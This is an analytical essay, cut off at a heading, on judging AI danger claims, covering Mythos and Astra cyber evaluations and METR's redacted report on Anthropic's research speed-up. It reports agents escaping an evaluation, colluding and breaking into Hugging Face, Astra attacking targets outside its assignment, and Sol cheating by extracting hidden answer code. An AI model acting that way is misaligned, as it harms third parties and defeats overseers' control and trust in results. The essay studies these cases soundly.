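Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats sellers' claims and turns them into threats. Suppose a social media company tells advertisers that it can control what people buy, and a critic warns that the company can control what people think. Both assume, without checking, that the product works. Vinsel was mainly criticizing academics and journalists, but Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to talk of AI doom. By his definition, a critic can engage in criti-hype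 even if the seller's claim later turns out to be true.

### How a company rates the danger

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a test leads to a risk rating. The April 2025 version defines two levels of danger. A "High" model would make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a "Critical" model would open new ones, which in cybersecurity could mean attacking well-defended targets without human help.

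Staff can't attack a real power grid to see whether a model has reached either level, so they use tests that stand in for the harm. They try to get the model's best performance, because a refusal could be mistaken for inability. An internal safety group then compares the results with the definitions and recommends a rating to the company's leaders, who decide. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

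Dangerous capability tests are better at ruling danger out than at proving it. If a model fails the easy tasks, it probably can't do the hard ones either. If it passes everything, the company knows only that it can pass the tests, and may give it the higher rating as a precaution. OpenAI did this in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. A high rating can therefore mean either that a company has demonstrated a danger or that it can't rule one out.

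The company also rates its own product. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, calls this a conflict of interest. She wants AI companies to face independent oversight and real penalties, as airlines and banks do.

### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) said the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

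Anthropic said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. It wanted to develop better safeguards before releasing models this capable to everyone. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organizations could use the model to secure their software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits and planned to charge for use after that.

Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. The model was in the same class as Mythos but had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public.

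Many critics had already called the April announcement marketing. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt*, compared it to OpenAI's statement about GPT-2. His title comes from a phrase that Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, used in the 1970s to describe how IBM's salespeople scared customers away from his products. Kherroubi Garcia argues that AI companies now stress the danger of their own products to make themselves seem the only ones fit to control them. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who makes a similar point that the industry has used the "too dangerous to release" tactic before. Neither argument depends on what Mythos could do, so neither can show that Anthropic's claims were false.

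Companies have made true stories sound more alarming by leaving out details. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's testing, describes how the model got a person to solve an online puzzle meant to keep bots out. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the system card doesn't mention the prompts and interventions from the people running the test. The writer Yuval Noah Harari and others then repeated the story.

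Khlaaf's objections to the Mythos announcement were more specific. In April comments listed by the AI Now Institute, she told The Observer that Anthropic hadn't compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or said how often it reported flaws that weren't real. She complained in The Guardian that the restricted release kept independent experts from checking the claims. All of these complaints can be checked against later evidence.

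Others took the restricted release as a sign of sincerity. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that Anthropic was giving up an enormous amount of money, since releasing Mythos would probably push its annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic may have been building excitement for an unfinished model before selling shares. Mythos was finished enough for outsiders to test within days, which counts against that suspicion. But Anthropic released a model of the same class only nine weeks later, so it gave up much less than Wiblin suggested.

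### Testing Mythos on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute published its own results within about a week of Anthropic's announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

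| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

(Cooling Tower is a second simulation, which includes industrial equipment.)

Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. Three completions are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and two models that each succeeded half the time would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of comparisons with ten attempts each. The newer version also did better on Cooling Tower, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its improvement. The first version of Mythos also completed more steps on average than Opus 4.6, 22 compared with 16.

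The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The results also depended on spending. Mythos was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, thought the institute's analysis supported Anthropic's claims. He also highlighted Drew Breunig's argument that, if more spending keeps revealing more flaws, defenders will have to outspend attackers.

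The institute calculates time horizons in cybersecurity from a separate set of shorter tasks. In February it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Mythos solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a much smaller token limit, so the test could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability. The institute had timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest, which is also a weakness of METR's chart.

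### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic had claimed that Mythos was a leap in both finding security flaws and working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the two skills separately, and the evidence is much better for exploitation. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

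This also cleared up an argument about whether Mythos was better than GPT-5.5. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos, which was about equal to it. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was stronger, but some of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated, which hid the gap.

It's harder to tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Among 21 organizations Epoch examined, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's partners also praised the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

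The rise could still have come from the extra searching. Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of it, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security company AISLE says some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it in a huge body of code, but the result weakens Anthropic's claim that Mythos was exceptional.

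Mythos had less impressive results on curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, where it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers said that false alarms were few, but the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Several AI scanners had already checked curl, so there may not have been much left to find.

Khlaaf was therefore right to ask for comparisons and error rates, and Epoch's analysis only partly provides them. Researchers could fill the gap by giving Mythos, an older model and conventional tools the same code and budget, then counting the real flaws and false alarms for each. Overall, Epoch thinks the abilities aren't just hype, but that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably comes mainly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

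Some skeptics accept that Mythos is capable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it "awfully good at coding" for its time, but notes that it was close to the trend on Epoch's general index. He was responding to alarm about METR's estimate that Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. He expected it to complete under 20% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Marcus and Epoch don't contradict each other, because a model can be well ahead of the trend in cybersecurity and close to it overall.

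Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, objects that people treated the danger as new. He cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given, while GPT-3.5 exploited almost none. This is a fair correction to stories in which the ability appeared suddenly. But a steady improvement can still be dangerous, and GPT-4 didn't complete anything comparable to the institute's 32-step attack.

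Anthropic had also warned that such abilities would soon spread to people who might misuse them. In another evaluation, the AI Security Institute found that an open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity, a smaller gap than in 2025. If that gap held, a freely downloadable model would match Mythos's April abilities between about August and November 2026. Nobody could restrict who used such a model, so Anthropic's program would give defenders a few months' head start at best.

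### GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra began as a precaution. On August 7, 2026, the company said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

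Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench and far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test with newer flaws. The UK institute then tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that Astra launched supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Such attacks reach victims through software they rely on.

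This result reflects the models' behavior as well as their skill. A model that can carry out such an attack may not do so unprompted, so 29.2% is a minimum for how often Astra could succeed. Some of the gap between Astra and Sol may also come from a difference in their tendency to exceed instructions. That tendency may matter as much for safety as the ability to carry out the attack.

None of these results directly shows that Astra could defeat a well-defended company. They are good evidence of a large improvement over Sol, but weaker evidence that Astra meets the definition of Critical. Customers also can't use the tests without filters to judge how well the filters work.

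The marketing explanation also has some support here. OpenAI advertised Astra as state of the art in cybersecurity, so the same ability appeared as both a danger and a selling point. It also launched the model two days after giving it the highest danger rating. But by then OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. If it had wanted only publicity, it could have announced the danger and kept training.

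### Novices and experts in biology

Cybersecurity claims are fairly easy to check because an attack on a simulated network either works or doesn't. In biology, the danger depends on what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial in which some of the 153 novices could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet.

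The main outcome was whether people completed a whole series of laboratory tasks. About four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI hindering people slightly or helping them substantially.

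In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a project needs a good plan and good laboratory work, and a model raises anyone's chance of a good plan from 20% to 60%. The chance of overall success would rise from 1% to 3% for a novice whose laboratory work succeeds 5% of the time, and from 16% to 48% for an expert whose laboratory work succeeds 80% of the time. A trial with 153 novices could easily miss the novices' gain, while experts would soon notice their own.

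The models were also about a year apart. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent biologists, but it provides little evidence about what Mythos 5 can do for a specialist. Anthropic's claim is harder for outsiders to check than the cybersecurity results, because publishing the details could help an attacker. This gives readers more reason to be cautious about the claim, even if Anthropic is right to keep the details private.

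### When a seller's claim is true

A commercial motive makes a company's announcement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the announcement false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. The company would announce the danger 80% of the time if it were real and 40% if it weren't, because the publicity is useful. Hearing the announcement should raise the estimate only to 46%. Now suppose a government laboratory runs a test that would be positive 90% of the time for a dangerous model and 10% for a safe one. A positive result raises the estimate from 46% to 88%, and the company's motive doesn't affect this second increase.

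The numbers are invented, but something similar happened with Mythos. Skeptics had good reason to doubt Anthropic's announcement on April 7. After the UK institute's results, they could still doubt that Mythos was a big advance in finding flaws or a threat to well-defended networks, but the basic claim about its hacking ability no longer rested on Anthropic's word. (The institute still depended on Anthropic for access to the model.)

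Costly decisions are also useful evidence, though a company can have several reasons for them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Giving up a release is an expensive way to get attention, but it also made commercial sense because customers don't want an agent that ignores its limits. The decision is better evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously than that the model was unusually powerful.

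Fear may not be good advertising with the general public. In an August statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that people view AI negatively and called this a big problem. He denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause and blamed a long-standing distrust of companies and governments. Amodei has his own interests in the matter, though. A warning that puts off the public could also still impress investors or companies that buy security software.

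The hardest event to explain as marketing happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks the main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scoring software worked.

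Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI didn't choose the story or its timing. The agents had also reached a real company's systems, which the simulations couldn't test. The break-in shows that the abilities measured in the tests can cause real damage, but a single case can't show how often such attacks would succeed, or whether they would work against a bank with a large security team.

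Khlaaf attributes the same event to inadequate precautions at OpenAI. She told Bloomberg in September that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. If she is right, headlines about machines going rogue gave the agents too much credit and should have put more blame on OpenAI. Her explanation is compatible with OpenAI's rating of Astra, because a model can be capable of serious attacks and still escape only because of weak security.

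## METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can test a released model's hacking skills, but they can't see how quickly a company's next models are improving, or why. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On November 5 they reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier because of this report, though Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

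### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR saw much more than outsiders usually do. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases, and the interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics.

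uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces the opening of METR's report in German. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and they disagreed among themselves. They also thought a large acceleration was surprising in principle. Research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so something else would have to increase a lot to speed it up.

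METR argues that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index began rising faster, that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and that most of the increase came from using AI in research.

### A steeper line since October 2025

METR estimates that AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Even at the low end of that interval, a year of progress at the new rate would equal 18 months at the earlier rate.

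The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

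The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related objection, according to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Ord estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 after allowing for that gain. Over one year, the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 is half a year of progress at the old pace, so the dispute is whether Anthropic can repeat a gain of that size. If Ord is right, the line should flatten unless the company keeps increasing the size of its training runs by similar amounts.

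METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave a speed-up of around two. But these variations can't correct for an unrepresentative baseline, and METR says Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been a third faster, the estimated speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4.

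The speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models rather than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

AECI also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in messier work. But METR sees signs that the index has sometimes missed real progress. For example, mathematics scores haven't accelerated much, even as models have begun solving famous open problems.

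### Why METR ruled out computing power

METR says it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power than it did a year ago. But if steady growth in computing power produces a steady rise in the index, computing power would make the line steeper only if it grew faster than before.

This is probably the most secure step, because METR could look at records of computing power instead of asking people for their impressions. But it doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company's total computing power can grow smoothly while one model gets an unusually large share of it.

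If computing power is ruled out, several possible causes besides AI remain, such as hiring, better data or a research breakthrough. Rodriguez says these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this number very uncertain. The AI Futures Project converted 80% of a doubling into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Even if the 80% is right, the same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end.

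Researchers told METR that AI mostly worked as an assistant and rarely made important contributions alone. One said they had found promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR also saw early signs of AI doing research without help in several parts of the training process. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work by August, under human supervision, according to the company's own figures.

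Rodriguez adds that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. The timing suggests a link, but it is weak evidence for an 80% share, because METR thinks other causes also mattered a lot in that period. The share could still have grown to 80% by October 2026, as METR believes, but the start date doesn't show that it did. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

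### Staff who felt twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

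Simple arithmetic shows how large that second problem can be. Suppose a fraction w of a project's original time goes on things AI can't shorten, such as waiting for a training run, and AI makes someone s times as fast at the rest. The whole project then goes 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s) times as fast.

| Time that AI can't shorten | Staff six times as fast | Staff twelve times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 5.7 |
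| 25% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 |

If half the time the work takes is fixed, a twelvefold gain in staff speed is compatible with METR's estimate of a twofold gain for the company. Raising the staff's gain from sixfold to twelvefold would then add little to the company's overall gain.

People may also mean different things by productivity. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain for Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked whether the company would be just as happy without AI if every technical employee could do four hours' work in one. In May, METR (2026) had already said that a survey used in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such effects.

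Output can be counted instead, but the counts also need interpreting. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. An experiment would be better evidence, and METR's *研究笔记* (research notes) describes a pilot from late November. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up the same training script. Such a trial measures the difference between two models without asking participants how productive they feel.

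### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, while METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on redacted material, and METR says Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress.

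That analysis matters because METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data in the next 12 months, and so thinks there is a significant risk of even faster progress. It isn't confident about this, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, for reasons readers can't see.

METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. As a result, the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR considers ideal.

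Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious argument if METR is right about the danger, because publishing the methods could make it worse. The argument also suits Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to keep the same details secret.

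### Changed minds and the stock-market listing

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, now gives roughly a one-in-three chance that companies will build it within the next year. Both researchers and the AI 2027 forecasters were responding to the same METR report, so their reactions don't independently confirm its finding.

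Shlegeris also replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted. He may well be right, but then critics who find a flaw in the published argument can't tell how much it weakens the conclusion. Naam's complaint about the missing evidence therefore has force even if everything METR wrote is accurate.

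The timing is another reason for suspicion, because Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later in November. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals otherwise. An outside report that this plan is already working could help sell the shares. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that using AI in research may make capabilities advance faster than safety measures.

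But METR reached the conclusions itself, and it doesn't accept payment for its assessments. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also criticized Anthropic's public risk report from August, saying it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### Anthropic's own twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development. In August, it said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. Its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of at least 1.5, and its last public report before METR's said progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2".

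These statements conflict with METR's numbers less than the headlines suggest. The estimate of 1.9 is below 2, and its interval is wide in both directions. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, which is almost at the threshold. The August report also covered events only up to July 15, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so it came too early to cover Models 3 and 4.

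Still, a company can't reasonably treat 1.97 as safe and 2.03 as dangerous when its measurement is this imprecise. It has to decide in advance whether to act when it is sure it has crossed the threshold or when it can no longer rule that out. OpenAI took the second, more cautious course with Astra's cybersecurity rating in August. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications.

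### Trusting an evaluator with secret evidence

Outsiders can be fairly confident that METR saw extensive evidence and reported its view honestly. In May, it had publicly said that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, which an evaluator beholden to Anthropic would be unlikely to do. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't confirming what it already believed.

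Honest evaluators can misread evidence, and outsiders often catch such mistakes, as Titotal did with the AI 2027 graph. Outsiders cannot check METR's 80% estimate, so it deserves less confidence than the slope of the index, which comes with an interval and has some support in public data. When Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4, or models built from them, outsiders can also test whether they are as capable as the internal scores imply. Those tests would not show how much of the improvement came from AI, even if the results matched the internal scores perfectly.

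A second team with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the confidential material public. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least show the evidence to people the company hadn't chosen. Either step would help more than another endorsement from someone who has read only the public version.

Anthropic has agreed to somewhat tighter rules for METR's continuing work as an embedded evaluator, which McCandlish says is separate from the November assessment. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will get similar access to Anthropic's risk team, and the company can request redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. One category is model architecture, so if Anthropic interprets it broadly, outsiders may still not learn what is driving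 the speed-up.

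## Why the same results are read differently

Within days of METR's report on Anthropic, several forecasters had changed the dates in their forecasts, while critics wanted to see the redacted evidence first. People also split over other evidence about AI, but not always into the same groups. The table gives each group's common positions, though its members also disagree with one another. Italics mark positions inferred from a group's general arguments because its members have said little about that kind of evidence.

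| Evidence | Ethics and fairness scholars | Safety researchers | Independent skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| "General" benchmarks | For a narrow, well-defined task, with separate results for different groups of people | As a rough guide to progress, until the test is saturated | Weakly, and only if the model couldn't have practiced for it |
| Failures on altered questions | *Yes, if similar failures could harm users* | *As real weaknesses, if newer models still have them* | Strongly, if they show that the model relied on a shortcut |
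| ARC-AGI | *As a score on one kind of puzzle* | *As one more trend, if the test conditions stay the same* | Yes, if the puzzles are new to the model (Chollet) and it finds the intended rule (Mitchell) |
| Scaling curves | *For training loss only* | For training loss, and more cautiously for abilities | *For training loss, but not for general ability* |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | *Only with an account of what the number means* | For the overall trend | For checking claims of a sudden leap (Marcus) |
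| METR's time horizon | *For software tasks like METR's* | For the growth rate more than for any one model | Very little, because of the 50% success rate and the focus on software (Marcus) |
| Records of real work | *Strongly, if they show whom the system fails* | Yes, if the mix of tasks stays the same | *Strongly, if companies publish the failures too* |
| Dated forecasts | No, because they are hype (Bender and Hanna) | Yes, if the assumptions are public and someone scores the result (AI Futures Project) | Not as a basis for policy (Narayanan and Kapoor) |
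| Dangerous capability tests | If outsiders can check them and see the error rates (Khlaaf) | Yes, with an unclear result as a reason for caution | For the skill, but not for the panic about it (Marcus) |
| METR's report on Anthropic | *Very little, while the evidence is secret* | Strongly (Greenblatt, Shlegeris) or with a smaller speed-up (Ord) | *Very little, until Anthropic publishes more* |

All three groups seem most willing to accept records of real work, and they differ most over forecasts tied to specific dates. Nobody accepts or rejects all the evidence, so enthusiasm for AI or dislike of it can't explain the pattern.

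### What people want to know

Ethics and fairness scholars mostly ask whether a system is fit for a particular use, while safety researchers ask where the most advanced systems are heading. *Benchmarking Culture*, by the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, describes evaluation as measuring the gap between what people have said they expect of a system and what it does, using a definition that he and Raji adapted for a course in 2025. A hospital may expect a model to work equally well for all its patients, while a forecaster may have expected it to be only slightly better than last year's. The same model can reasonably disappoint the hospital and alarm the forecaster.

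Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar choice in the philosophy of testing. Some philosophers treat validity as a property of the test, and others as a property of the conclusion drawn from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka take the second view, on which it makes no sense to call a benchmark valid without saying what for. Branford and Kraft cite a list of four purposes for evaluating AI: improving a model, choosing one, deciding whether it is ready for use, and learning what it can do. Forecasting isn't on the list, and advice written for the other purposes often doesn't suit it. A hospital, for example, needs separate results for each group of patients, but a forecaster can learn very little from them about next year's models.

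A survey gives some direct evidence that the question matters. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics to rate methods for investigating four risks, including skill erosion, biased decisions and human extinction. Some methods, such as testing a safeguard with users, involved studying people, while others, such as building an automated benchmark, did not.

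For serious harms that are already happening, sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated studies of people 0.74 points higher than methods without people. Technical researchers also preferred studies of people, but by 0.32 points less. The preference shrank by 0.38 points for less serious harms and by 0.33 for future ones. If these effects simply add up, sociotechnical researchers would be almost neutral about how to study a minor future harm (0.03), and technical researchers would slightly prefer methods without people (−0.29). The severity and timing of a harm therefore each mattered about as much as the researcher's field.

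Some disagreements disappear once people see that they were asking different questions, but others remain even when the question is the same. METR's first trial with programmers only seemed to contradict its time horizons, as did Marcus's view of Claude Mythos Preview and Epoch AI's. But Naam and the AI Futures Project both want to know how soon AI will do real research, and they still disagree widely. So do Ord and METR about the size of Anthropic's speed-up. Different questions explain the argument over "general" benchmarks much better than they explain arguments among forecasters.

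### Which mistake people fear

A test can make a system look more or less capable than it is. Fairness scholars have mostly documented the first error, as with face recognition that worked badly for some groups. Safety researchers worry more about the second, because a company might unknowingly release a dangerous model.

The mistake someone fears affects how much proof they want. If p is the probability of a danger, a precaution is worth taking when

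p × cost of missing the danger > (1 − p) × cost of a needless precaution

If missing a danger would be nine times as bad as taking a needless precaution, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. If the two would be equally bad, the chance has to be above 50%. Two people can therefore agree that there is a 30% chance of danger and disagree about whether to take the precaution.

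People can also have good reasons to score the same attempts differently. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some of its tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The newsletter article *The Automated Understudy* reports the three time horizons that METR calculated:

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours |
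| Left those attempts out | About 71 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at METR's recent rate. An employer should use the lowest, because an agent that cheats hasn't done the job. A safety researcher may care more that the model found the hidden code, though a longer time horizon is an odd way to record that. METR said it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

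Independent skeptics often fear accepting a scientific claim that turns out to be false. This worry is sensible, but it can lead them to mistake a model's failure for a permanent limit. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers built models to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did badly, and some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle. To conclude that, they would first have to rule out other causes, such as too little data or missing information about the families. Skeptics of AI capability likewise have to rule out a poor harness, an impossible puzzle or too small a budget. Recht doubts claims that something can't be done, on the grounds that some high school student will change the rules slightly and do it.

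The groups can fear different mistakes and still take each other's risks seriously. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers rated the seriousness of the four risks similarly. Most were recruited through a conference meant to bring the fields together, so the survey probably missed the people most hostile to the other side. But it suggests that someone can take human extinction seriously and still think a benchmark is poor evidence about it.

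### What people believed beforehand

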